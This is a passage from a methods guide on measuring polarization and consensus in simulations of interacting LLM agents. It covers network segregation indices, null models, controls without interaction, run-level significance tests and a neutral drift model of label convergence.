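Q = Σ [I꜀/M − (K꜀/2M)²]

For each camp c, I꜀ is the number of internal ties, meaning ties between two of its members, and K꜀ is the total number of ties its members have, counting internal ties twice.

**Local agreement** is the average similarity between an agent and its neighbours. *MTOS* (2025) calculates it for each agent, averages across agents, and calls the result the Echo Chamber Index. On a scale from −1 to +1, a simple version is

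A = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/kᵢ) × Σⱼ (1 − |xᵢ − xⱼ|/2)

where the second sum runs over the neighbours of agent i.

**The cross-camp reply rate** is the number of replies between opposing camps divided by the number of all replies.

**The homophily index** of Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues applies when agents choose whom to listen to. It is the mean opinion distance between an agent and the peers it ignored, minus the mean distance between the agent and the peers it listened to. A positive value means agents listened mainly to those who agreed with them.

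### A network of six agents

Suppose agents A and B hold opinion +1, C holds +0.5, D holds −0.5, and E and F hold −1. A, B and C are all connected to one another, as are D, E and F. The only connection between the two groups joins the moderates, C and D.

The network has seven ties, six internal and one external, so the E-I index is (1 − 6)/7 = −0.71.

For assortativity, the average opinion at the end of a tie is 0, because the two sides mirror each other. Multiplying the two opinions on each of the seven ties gives 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25, which add up to 3.75. C and D have three ties each and the others have two, so Σ kᵢxᵢ² is 9.5. Assortativity is therefore (3.75/7) ÷ (9.5/14) = 0.79.

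Both values suggest strong segregation, but chance alone would not give an E-I index of zero here. To find out what it would give, researchers can keep the ties fixed and shuffle the opinions among the agents. With three positive and three negative agents, there are only 20 ways to assign the camps:

| External ties | E-I index | Number of assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.71 | 2 |
| 4 | +0.14 | 8 |
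| 5 | +0.43 | 10 |

The average score across the 20 assignments is +0.20, because each agent has three possible opponents and only two possible allies. The observed score is the lowest possible, but 2 of the 20 assignments produce it, so the p-value is 0.10. No three-against-three split on this network could reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

Assortativity provides stronger evidence because it also reflects that the only link between the camps joins the two moderates. Only 2 of the 180 distinct ways to arrange the six opinions give an assortativity of 0.79 or more, so the p-value is 0.01.

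The next table gives all six indices for this network, assuming that every tie carries one reply and that agents pay attention only to their neighbours.

| Index | Observed | Average after shuffling | If all six agents agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion assortativity | 0.79 | −0.21 | undefined |
| E-I index | −0.71 | 0.20 | −1 |
| Modularity of the camps | 0.36 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Local agreement | 0.81 | 0.43 | 1 |
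| Cross-camp reply rate | 14% | 60% | 0% |
| Homophily index | 1.32 | 0 | 0 |

In larger populations there are too many arrangements to list, so researchers draw a few thousand at random.

### Shuffling the opinions or rewiring the ties

Another null model keeps each agent's opinion fixed and rewires the ties. The software picks two ties, say A–B and C–D, replaces them with A–D and C–B, and repeats this many times. Every agent keeps the same number of ties but gets different neighbours.

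The two null models can give different results. Suppose the dissenter in LONE DISSENTER is connected to all nine other agents, who have no ties to one another. Every tie is external, so the E-I index is +1. Rewiring that preserves each agent's number of ties can't change this network, so the expected score is also +1 and the result looks unremarkable. Shuffling the opinions usually moves the dissenter to a position with only one tie, where the index is −0.78, and the expected score falls to −0.60. The results differ because rewiring holds the dissenter's number of ties fixed, so only shuffling counts the dissenter's popularity as part of the pattern to be explained.

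Shuffling opinions among the agents suits a network that the researchers imposed, because the question is whether opinions line up with the ties. When agents build the network themselves, rewiring the ties also helps, because it accounts for some agents being much more active or popular than others. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) used rewiring and found that Moltbook's modularity was substantially higher than expected. This is evidence that the agents form communities, but not that the communities hold different opinions. Even a clear match between ties and opinions doesn't establish persuasion, because neighbours who copy one another at random also come to agree.

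The choice of reference value can reverse a conclusion. Hanneman and Riddle, in *Introduction to social network methods*, analyse a network of organisations that exchange information, with 14 internal and 50 external ties among three groups. The E-I index is 0.563. The group sizes keep it from falling below 0.25, so they rescale it to the possible range. They get −0.167 and describe a very modest tendency toward closure. But random ties would give an unrescaled index of 0.467, so the organisations had slightly more contact across groups than chance predicts, though the difference is not significant (p = 0.203). Niezink (2025), in *The E-I index uncovered*, uses the same data to argue for choosing the reference value carefully, and warns that researchers often misinterpret these tests.

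Neither null model corrects for the simulation's settings. When Ye and colleagues raised the probability that an agent is active in a round from 0.3 to 0.5, assortativity in the reply network, calculated from stance groups, rose by 0.07 to 0.11 in all four models, although no agent changed its stance. Rewriting the personas from bullet points to prose lowered assortativity by 0.19 for GPT-5.2. Across the two versions, the GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but the same target only 55%.

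The raw share of contacts within stance groups can mislead. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same rewrite raised this share by 7 percentage points but had no reliable effect on assortativity. Assortativity adjusts for how often each group sends and receives replies, so the increase probably reflects a change in which groups were active rather than a stronger preference for agents with the same stance.

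### Why random networks look polarized

Researchers studying real platforms often don't know users' opinions, so they infer the camps from the ties between users. In *Separating Polarization from Noise*, Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021) tested eight measures used in such studies. Each is computed on a network that an algorithm has already divided into two sides.

| Measure | What it is based on |
|---|---|
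| Random walk controversy | Whether a random walk along the ties ends at a well-connected user on the side where it started |
| Adaptive random walk controversy | The same, with the number of well-connected users adjusted to network size |
| Betweenness centrality controversy | Whether ties between the sides carry unusually many of the shortest paths |
| Boundary polarization | Whether users on the border have more ties to their own side's interior than to others on the border |
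| Dipole polarization | How far apart the sides are after the best-connected users' positions, set to −1 and +1, spread along the ties |
| E-I index | Ties between the sides against ties within them |
| Adaptive E-I index | The same, corrected for sides of unequal size |
| Modularity | Ties within the sides against the number expected by chance |

All eight measures gave high scores to random networks that were about as sparse as real ones. The main reason is that the algorithm looks for the division with the fewest ties across it, and a sparse network nearly always has a division with few. For example, suppose 100 agents form a ring, each connected to the two beside it, with 50 supporters and 50 opponents placed at random. About half the ties join a supporter to an opponent, so the E-I index for the real camps is about 0. An algorithm that ignores opinions will cut the ring into two halves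 joined by two ties, which gives an index of −0.96.

Scores approached zero only in denser networks. Betweenness centrality controversy, for instance, did so at about ten ties per user, whereas the real networks averaged three. Very well-connected users raised some scores further, because random walks stop when they reach one and so seldom cross to the other side. Differences in size between the two sides also affected every measure to some extent.

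Salloum and colleagues illustrate the problem with two Twitter networks. A network about a British election debate scored 0.57 on random walk controversy, but randomly rewired versions averaged 0.27, so the network's size and number of ties per user account for about half the score. A Finnish network about a law on transgender rights scored higher, at 0.68, but its rewired versions averaged 0.74, so it was less divided than expected by chance.

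Their correction subtracts the average score of the rewired networks from the observed score:

corrected score = observed score − mean score of rewired networks

Each network was rewired 500 times, and the algorithm was run again on every rewired network to find new sides. Rerunning it is essential because, if the original sides were kept, only the original network would be scored on sides chosen to fit it. A second version of the measure divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewired networks' scores.

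They tested the correction on 203 Twitter networks that a researcher had classified as polarized or not, mostly by reading samples of the tweets. They measured how well each score separated the two kinds, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The uncorrected measures scored between 0.20 and 0.53. The correction improved them by 38% to 220%, and the worst corrected measure scored higher than the best uncorrected one. The simple E-I index and its adaptive version were among the best. The labels reflect one researcher's judgement of what people wrote, which can differ from how they connected. However, errors in the labels are unlikely to favour the corrected scores so consistently.

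Researchers who simulate agents can avoid much of this problem by defining the camps from the agents' private opinions. They still need a reference distribution, because camp sizes and well-connected agents affect the scores even when the camps are known. Corrected scores are harder to interpret on their own, so Salloum and colleagues suggest reporting the raw score beside its expected value.

### Closure when nearly everyone agrees

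Near-consensus alone can produce an extreme closure score. In one of Bin Tareaf's runs with highly agreeable agents, 98 of 100 agents ended on the same side. If all 100 were connected at random, only about 4% of ties would connect agents on opposite sides, and the E-I index would be −0.92.

That score is more extreme than the average of −0.84 in Larooij and Törnberg's follow network, where the segregation was real. Group sizes can't explain their result, because their personas reflected the actual distribution of party support in the United States, where neither party has close to a 98% majority.

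Local agreement has the same defect as closure. In SMALL GAP it is at least 0.99 for any network in which every agent has a neighbour. The homophily index, by contrast, is close to zero when opinions barely differ, because the differences in distance must also be small. A score near zero in a converged population is therefore weak evidence that its agents listened to everyone equally. Measuring homophily in the first round, while opinions still differ, avoids this problem.

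Comparing a score with the average score under shuffled opinions corrects for the expected value, but it doesn't restore the information lost when nearly all agents agree. If the shuffled average is already −0.92, the index can fall by only another 0.08 before reaching its minimum of −1. Researchers should then report that the population is close to consensus and make no claim about segregation.

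### Feeds that create the segregation they measure

If the software selects messages by similarity of opinion, the exposure network is segregated before any agent has responded. Suppose each agent in EQUAL CAMPS sees only the four agents with the closest opinions. Every contact is then within a camp, so the E-I index of the exposure network is −1 whatever the agents write. Replies are just as segregated, because agents can answer only what they see.

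Milder versions are common. Bin Tareaf's feed scored each post on its similarity to the reader's opinion and on its likes and recency. A post from someone who shared the reader's opinion scored one point higher than a post from someone at the opposite end of the scale, the same advantage as being two rounds newer. The formula also used the agents' private opinions, which no real platform could observe. Bin Tareaf recognised the possible circularity and reran ten conditions without the similarity term and three with similarity based on each agent's most recent public stance.

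Changing the feed is the most direct test of whether it causes agents to segregate by belief. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reproduces an echo-chamber simulation in which agents saw neighbours with similar beliefs, and adds conditions in which they see neighbours with opposing beliefs or neighbours chosen without regard to belief. If segregation appears only when agents see neighbours with similar beliefs, the feed is the cause.

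Researchers can also compare the posts an agent sees with the replies it writes in the same run. If 20% of the posts it sees come from opponents and 20% of its replies go to opponents, the agent shows no preference, however segregated the reply network looks. If only 5% of its replies go to opponents, it is avoiding them. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues removed the feed's influence altogether. Each agent read its peers' statements and named the peers it took seriously, and the software never used the distance between opinions.

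### What to record during a run

Most of these indices are impossible to reconstruct from a transcript, because it contains the messages but not who saw them. The software should save:

- each agent's private opinion and the round in which it gave it
- every follow and unfollow, so that the network can be rebuilt for any round
- every message shown to an agent, with its author and its position in the feed
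- the messages that the feed could have shown but left out
- every action, including silence, with the target of each reply or repost
- the peers each agent chose to heed or ignore, if it had that choice
- failed calls and any substitute actions

It matters when opinions are measured, because influence can look like selective contact. Suppose an agent at −0.5 reads a post by an agent at +0.5 and is persuaded to move to +0.5. A researcher using final opinions would count this as contact between allies, although the two agents were in opposing camps at the time. Researchers should therefore use the last opinion each agent gave before the contact. If they ask for opinions only every five rounds, as Bin Tareaf did, they will still misclassify some contacts.

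## Comparing with populations that do not interact

An index describes the state of a population but not how it got there. Agents that never exchange a message may still converge or drift apart during a long run, and random variation in their answers affects every index. To attribute a result to interaction, researchers need to know what the same agents would have done without it.

### Four populations to compare

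Each row of the table adds one thing to the row above it.

| Population | What the agents do | What the row adds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent resampling | Fresh copies of each agent answer the question several times | Random variation in answers |
| Repeated surveys without peers | Each agent answers every round and remembers its own answers | Drift over time |
| Private writing | Each agent also writes as much text as in a discussion, but no other agent reads it | The effect of composing arguments |
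| Full interaction | The agents read one another's messages | The influence of other agents |

Agents in the second row can drift because they reread their own answers, or because the model tends to produce a particular answer. Private writing can move them further, since an agent that argues for a position adds supporting text to its own input. The change between the first and last rounds of a discussion includes all of these effects as well as the influence of other agents.

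The control also has to leave out whatever the claim is about. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) had two rival campaigns send messages to networks of agents that also read one another's opinions, and compared the results with matched runs without campaigns. On some of the eight claims they tested, opinion drift in the matched runs accounted for a sizeable part of the apparent campaign effect. These runs are the right control for a claim about campaigns, but not for one about interaction, because the agents still influenced one another. Opinions also became less diverse in the runs without campaigns, but the comparison can't establish whether interaction was the reason.

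Sometimes an effect nearly disappears when agents are isolated. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) looked for five social behaviours, such as agreeing and taking the lead, and found at least one of them in 64.3% of messages in groups but only 4.2% of messages from isolated agents. Part of that difference follows from how the behaviours are defined, since an isolated agent has nobody to agree with or lead. Opinion indices avoid this problem because agents can report an opinion whether or not they interact.

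### Resampling each agent's own answers

A resampling null shows what values an index takes when agents answer independently:

1. Ask each agent the question about 20 times without discussion, each time in a separate copy of its conversation.
2. Draw one answer at random from each agent's own set. Together, the draws form an artificial population.
3. Calculate the index for that population.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
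5. Count the artificial populations whose index is at least as extreme as the observed one. If there are b of them among B, then p = (b + 1) ÷ (B + 1).

Adding 1 counts the observed population as one of the possibilities, so p is never zero. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) applies this rule with 5,000 resamples, so the smallest p-value it can report is 1/5,001, or about 0.0002. Resampling understates the variance of the noise by 20% on average with five answers per agent in step 1, and by 5% with 20 answers.

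Each agent's draw must come from its own answers, because pooling answers across agents would erase the differences between personas. If the personas alone always put five agents at −1 and five at +1, every artificial population has a variance of 1. Finding EQUAL CAMPS after a discussion is then no evidence that the discussion divided the agents.

The null also reveals the noise floor of an index, meaning its average value when there is no effect. For example, suppose 24 agents each choose at random among three answers, the same numbers of agents and labels as in one of Tanaka's experiments. The true share of each answer is 1/3, so the true concentration U is also 1/3, or 0.33. But chance makes the observed shares uneven, and squaring them gives the more common answers extra weight. The expected value of the estimate Û is

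E[Û] = U + (1 − U)/N = 1/3 + (2/3)/24 = 0.36

About one population in twenty would reach 0.42 or more. With only eight agents, the average itself is 0.42, so small populations look more aligned than large ones even before the agents interact. Tanaka therefore calls the squared-frequency estimate a finite-sample proxy when comparing population sizes. Researchers can remove the average bias with (NÛ − 1)/(N − 1), but they still need the resampled distribution to know how much Û varies by chance.

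Dispersion has a noise floor as well. If ten agents have the same typical answer and each rating has noise of 0.12, the standard deviation of their ratings will be between 0.06 and 0.17 in 95% of artificial populations. A value in that range is compatible with complete agreement.

A null distribution built from answers collected before the discussion accounts only for sampling noise. If the agents instead answer at the end of a control run without messages, the null distribution also accounts for drift over time. Agents in such a run never influence one another, so researchers can combine agents from different control runs. Five control runs with the same ten personas allow nearly ten million combinations, although each persona still contributes only five independent histories.

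### Six models with and without discussion

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used repeated surveys without peers as their control. The table gives the standard deviation of opinions, which started at 0.47. For four models, the value without discussion is the value with discussion minus the reported difference.

| Model | With discussion | Without discussion | Change from start, with discussion | Difference from control |
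|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.31 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.35 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.39 | −0.08 |

Relative to the control without discussion, discussion affected GPT-4.1 agents the most, because they moved apart when left alone. A before-and-after comparison suggests instead that discussion had little effect on them and the most on Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. However, 0.31 of the 0.39 convergence among Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents also happened without discussion. The control also changes the direction of the estimated effect for Claude Sonnet 5, whose agents ended further apart with discussion than without it.

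The smaller differences are uncertain because the study had only three to five runs per condition. Its margins of error for dispersion in a related condition range from ±0.02 to ±0.05. The difference of 0.02 for Claude Opus 5 is therefore indistinguishable from zero, while the difference of 0.26 for GPT-4.1 is much too large to be explained by margins of this size.

**Committed personas.** The team also ran the control with five committed supporters and five committed opponents of subsidies.

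| Model | Dispersion with discussion | Dispersion without | Sign retention with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

Without discussion, all agents of the five models stayed on their assigned sides. With discussion, some GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents crossed the midpoint, so at least for these two models, the experiment is better evidence of social influence than the first one. Half of the Claude Opus 5 agents also moved by more than 0.5 during discussion, and none did without it.

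The paper describes the outward movement of GPT-4.1's supporters during discussion as radicalization. Discussion probably did not cause this movement, because GPT-4.1 populations were even more dispersed without discussion.

**Group identity.** The researchers then gave agents group labels that matched their opening stances, told them each group's position, and gave more weight to the views of their own group. GPT-4.1's dispersion rose from 0.47 to 0.58, while the other models' populations ended between 0.14 and 0.47. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues conclude that the labels made GPT-4.1 polarize outright. But GPT-4.1 reached 0.60 with neither labels nor discussion, so the labels may have kept discussion from bringing the agents together rather than pushed them apart. A control with labels but no discussion would distinguish these explanations.

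**Selective attention.** When agents heard only the peers they had chosen to take seriously, GPT-4.1's dispersion was 0.44, between its values with full discussion and with no discussion. Its homophily index was +0.49, compared with +0.33 for Claude Sonnet 5, +0.17 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and about zero for the other three. In populations that began neutral, selective attention produced no lasting disagreement, and dispersion ended at 0.03.

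The team also tested which mathematical model of opinion change best described each set of discussions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which agents average their neighbours' opinions but still give some weight to their own starting views, was the best fit in all five runs of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A model with a pull toward one common opinion best fitted four of the five Gemini 3.7 Flash runs, and a model with a pull toward the extremes best fitted all five Claude Sonnet 5 runs. No model was clearly the best fit for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

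A control population that does not interact is needed even when a model of social influence fits the data well. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which convergence results from social influence, fit the Claude Opus 5 discussions well, yet those agents converged just as much when they did not interact.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that their control removes both the other agents' statements and the task of writing a statement. Any difference between the interacting agents and the control could come from either change.

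### Writing without readers

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) separated the two in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. Each run had eight agents with the same model, instructions and settings. In most conditions, each agent also received a private brief. Half of the briefs stressed one set of priorities for dividing a budget, and half stressed another. The agents allocated $10 million in community grants in one scenario, Greenfield, and $5 million for a company's transition to AI in the other, Riverton.

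The outcome was unrelated to the budget. Agents filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after the run, and the researchers added up the absolute changes in the five trait scores to measure drift, which can range from 0 to 20. Drift measures how much the agents changed, not whether they polarized, but researchers could use the same controls with any opinion index.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift, Greenfield | Drift, Riverton |
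|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs, with discussion in two closed groups | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Briefs, with private writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| No briefs, with discussion in two closed groups | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| No briefs and no discussion | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

In a sixth condition, all eight agents received the same brief and could talk to one another. Discussions lasted 30 rounds, with four one-on-one conversations in each round.

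Compared with briefs alone, discussion raised drift by 0.92 in Greenfield (p = 0.0008) and 0.91 in Riverton (p = 0.004). Zheng and colleagues base their main claim on this comparison. But private writing also raised drift, by 0.69 and 0.71, about three quarters as much as discussion did. The differences between discussion and private writing were 0.23 (p = 0.14) and 0.20 (p = 0.39), and neither was statistically significant. A social effect is still possible, since the 95% intervals for these differences reach about 0.5 in both scenarios.

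The private-writing control matched the discussion runs in the number of calls to the model, with 720 for writing and 240 for updating memory in each run. It didn't match the amount of text, because this was not recorded in the earlier discussion runs. In every round, agents writing privately also had to reconsider their reasoning from another angle, which could itself change their answers, so the control may overstate the effect of writing alone.

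Even the drift of 0.76 and 0.71 in the brief-only condition was noise. The researchers ran the questionnaire at a temperature of 0.7, and when they repeated it at zero, agents with only a brief gave the same answers before and after. At temperature zero, the difference between discussion and briefs alone was 1.23 and 1.09. The researchers did not repeat the private-writing condition at that temperature, so it is unclear how much of this larger difference came from interaction.

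Tests on other models have a similar gap. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini showed significant increases in both scenarios, but only relative to the briefs-alone condition. GLM-4.7-Flash drifted by 4.15 without discussion, not far from the 5.67 expected from random answers, so its results can't show the effect of interaction.

A social effect can remain when interacting agents are compared with agents that write alone. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, the control agents wrote a post every round but read none, while others saw five posts from the previous round. The feed raised the similarity of the final posts' vocabulary by 0.008 among four small models and 0.011 among three larger ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both effects were clearly different from zero but tiny. The feed also ranked posts by likes, so the experiment would need a third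 condition with unranked posts to separate the effect of reading from that of ranking.

### Asking for a second answer

A control can be much shorter than a full run. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 exam questions. On 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed, each agent answered again in three separate copies of the conversation. It saw no other answers in the first copy, the other agents' answers in the second, and their answers and reasoning in the third.

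Agents changed 46.9% of their answers after seeing what the others had chosen, but they also changed 37.0% when they saw no other answers. In cases where an agent kept its answer when working alone, it adopted another agent's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing the others' choices, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. This label is a little too strong, because an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on another attempt. Applying the same definition to a second solo attempt would show how much of the apparent conformity comes from instability.

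The baseline depends on the instruction and the model. In a separate test, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Across models, the rate without peers ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. The control should therefore use the same model and instruction as the discussion and omit only the peers' messages.

### Why a run counts as one observation

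Agents that have influenced one another are not independent observations. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures this dependence as the share of the total variance that lies between runs. With k agents per run, the effective number of observations is

effective number = total number of agents ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

If five runs with ten agents each all reach complete consensus, but on a different opinion in each run, the ICC is 1 and the effective number of agents is 50/10 = 5. In one condition of the study by Zheng and colleagues, an ICC of 0.129 made 40 agents equivalent to 21 independent ones.

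That value came from the brief-only condition, where the agents had no contact. The ICC was lower in the discussion conditions, at −0.079 and 0.034. With five to eight runs, such estimates are too noisy to show whether interaction increased dependence, and a low estimate doesn't justify counting agents separately. The run is treated as the unit because, by design, agents in the same run shared a history. Population indices such as variance or concentration produce only one value per run, so there is little question of counting agents separately.

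Treating agents as independent can make weak evidence look overwhelming. Zheng and colleagues ran a version of the experiment without the software's usual memory summaries, three times with discussion and three times without. The Greenfield drifts were 2.00, 2.25 and 3.19 with discussion and 0.94, 0.69 and 0.69 without. Treating each agent as an independent observation gave p = 0.00000006, whereas treating each run as one observation gave p = 0.10.

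The same rule applies to messages and decisions. *OPINE-World* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, describes it as choosing tests to match the unit that generated the variation. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), that unit is the simulation seed, not an individual decision or pair of agents. The peer-voting study collected 35,616 posts in its main experiment but compared conditions within 112 blocks, each with its own combination of model, topic and seed.

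### Exact tests and their smallest p-values

A permutation test suits a small number of runs because it doesn't assume a normal distribution. Researchers calculate the difference between the two conditions' average indices, then recalculate it for every possible assignment of runs to conditions, keeping the number of runs in each condition the same. The p-value is the share of assignments that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

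With three runs per condition, there are 20 ways to assign the runs to conditions. Even if every discussion run scores higher than every control run, the mirror-image assignment, which swaps the two groups, gives an equally large difference. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, which is what Zheng and colleagues obtained without memory summaries. With eight runs against five, there are 1,287 assignments. Because the groups differ in size, the most extreme assignment has no mirror image, so p can be as low as 1/1,287, or about 0.0008.

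If each discussion run has a matched control with the same personas and topic, researchers can use a paired test. A sign-flip test takes the difference within each of the n pairs and considers all 2ⁿ combinations of plus and minus signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the differences with their ranks by absolute size, but it has the same minimum because it uses the same sign combinations.

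| Runs per condition | Smallest p, unpaired permutation | Smallest p, sign-flip or Wilcoxon | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | none at p < 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 | about 2.0 standard deviations |
| 7 | 0.0006 | 0.016 | about 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | about 1.3 |
| 20 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | about 0.9 |

The last column is for an unpaired comparison, and the standard deviation is that of the index across runs of the same condition. Pairing removes differences between topics and personas, but a two-sided test with fewer than six pairs can never reach significance at the 0.05 level, so a paired design that small needs more runs or a different analysis.

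Making multiple comparisons increases the number of matched seeds needed. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) used the Wilcoxon test with seven matched seeds in a set of 24 comparisons. Dividing the 0.05 threshold equally among them would require p < 0.0021 for each. With seven pairs, the test can't produce a p-value below 0.016, so even a perfectly consistent effect would fail. Ten pairs would be enough for such an effect to pass.

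### Choosing the number of runs

Many studies have relied on a single run. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises this practice because a single run does not show how much results vary. It uses 30 runs with different random seeds.

A study needs enough runs to meet two conditions. The smallest possible p-value must be below the significance threshold, after any correction for multiple comparisons. The study must also be likely to detect the smallest difference that would matter. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) bases the number of seeds on the second condition, by calculating the minimum detectable effect. For an unpaired comparison with a 0.05 threshold and 80% power, a common approximation is

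runs per condition ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the index between runs and δ is the smallest difference of interest. Researchers should estimate σ from a pilot study and add a run or two when the calculated number of runs is small. If dispersion has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs and the smallest difference of interest is also 0.05, they need about 16 runs per condition.

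The comparison between discussion and private writing was inconclusive because the study had too few runs, eight with discussion and five with private writing. Applying the formula to the variation between Zheng and colleagues' runs, detecting a difference of 0.23 in Greenfield would take about 18 runs per condition. Detecting 0.20 in Riverton, where the discussion runs varied more, would take more than 50.

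More agents per run may make the index less noisy, but they don't add independent outcomes. Researchers should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until p falls below 0.05 raises the false-positive rate far above 5%.

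## Ruling out agreement or division by chance copying

A clear difference between interacting agents and a no-interaction control shows that messages changed the outcome, but not that the agents persuaded one another or that any of them preferred the answer they settled on. The cause may be chance copying, in which one agent's arbitrary answer becomes evidence for the next. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with the neutral drift that spreads genes with no advantage. Neither a control without messages nor resampling each agent's own answers can detect it, because no copying happens without messages.

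### Tanaka's model of neutral drift

In the model, N agents choose among K labels for the same object. An agent's belief is a list of K probabilities, one for each label it might use. Every interaction has three steps:

1. The software picks two different agents at random, a speaker and a listener.
2. The speaker draws m labels at random from its belief. The message y is the share of each label among the draws, so with m = 1 it is a single label.
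3. The listener moves a fraction α of the way toward the message, so its new belief is (1 − α) × old belief + α × y. The speaker's belief stays the same.

Suppose the labels are A, B and C, every agent starts with a probability of 1/3 for each, and α is 0.5. The first speaker is equally likely to say any of the three labels. If it happens to say A, the listener's probabilities become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, so the listener will say A two times out of three when it speaks next.

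The concentration U measures how far this process has gone. It is the sum of the squared average probabilities:

U = Σ x̄ₖ²

Here x̄ₖ is the average probability of label k across agents. U is 1/K when the labels are equally popular and 1 at consensus. A label's expected gains and losses cancel out, so over many runs the average of each x̄ₖ stays where it started. U still rises on average, because random movement in the averages increases the sum of their squares. The expected change in one interaction is

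E[ΔU] = 2α²V ÷ [N²(N − 1)] + α² ÷ (mN²) × E[1 − Σ x²]

V is the total squared distance between the agents' beliefs and the average belief, and the last sum runs over the speaker's probabilities. The first term would remain even if agents could transmit their exact probabilities, but it is zero while they all hold the same belief. The second term is the extra drift from sampling, which is positive unless the speaker is certain. A population of identical, undecided agents would therefore stay undecided if they exchanged full probabilities, whereas exchanging sampled words would alone be enough to push them toward agreement.

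Ignoring the differences between agents gives a simple formula for the number of interactions needed to reach a chosen threshold U*:

t ≈ (mN²/α²) × ln[(1 − 1/K) ÷ (1 − U*)]

With 24 agents, three labels, α = 0.5 and m = 1, the formula gives 2,304 × ln(6.67), or about 4,400, interactions to reach U = 0.9. The full equations, which include the differences between agents, give about 3,300 interactions for the average of U over many runs to reach 0.9, and single runs vary widely around that. The formula is more useful for showing how the time scales. Doubling the population or sending four labels per message instead of one quadruples the time, and doubling α cuts it to a quarter.

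If 24 such agents agreed after 100 interactions, drift would be an unlikely cause, because it would have raised the average U only from 0.33 to less than 0.4 by then.

### When a weak bias decides the winner

Real labels are seldom perfectly neutral. For two labels, Tanaka adds a small bias h that multiplies the odds of the favoured label by eʰ whenever an agent speaks. The chance that this label wins is then approximately logistic:

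P(favoured label wins) ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Γ)), with Γ = mNh/α

A bias of h = 0.02 makes an undecided agent choose the favoured label 50.5% of the time, which would be hard to notice in a single agent. The table uses α = 0.5 and m = 1.

| Agents | Γ | Chance that the favoured label wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.32 | 58% |
| 24 | 0.96 | 72% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |
| 800 | 32 | almost 100% |

In a large population, each message moves the average only slightly, so the random movements tend to cancel while the bias accumulates. Bias starts to outweigh chance around N = α/(m|h|), which is 25 agents here. Tanaka saw the same pattern when GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with eight agents but was consistently "Cat" with 800.

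### Tests on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

The main tests used populations of 2 to 32 agents and three made-up five-character labels, with no reward and no correct answer. Agents saw the last ten labels they had received, and a listener had to give its own answer before learning the speaker's. For each of the two models, Tanaka fit the rise of U at every population size N with a single value of α. The rate of the early rise fell roughly as 1/N², and the time to consensus grew roughly as N². In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents and ten labels, the rate of the early rise fell roughly as 1/m as message length m increased.

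The evidence on consensus time is weaker than the good fit suggests. Only one answer was recorded per agent, and two agents choosing at random among three labels will give the same answer a third of the time, so the smallest populations can appear to reach consensus too early. Runs stopped after 30 interactions per agent, and the averages include only runs that ended above the threshold, so they leave out slow runs of large populations. Each model was also run only five times at each population size.

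Tanaka left structured networks, mixed populations and biases from training data to future work. The tests also used meaningless labels, so they don't show how much drift contributes when agents can defend an opinion with arguments.

*Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes measuring a model's persuadability, which plays the role of α, before building a population from it. Two small Qwen models had persuadabilities of 0.07 and 0.25 on arithmetic questions. If these values applied to naming, drift would take about 13 times as long in a population of the first model as in one of the second. Ferreira has not yet tested the predictions about consensus.

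### Counting winners in naming games

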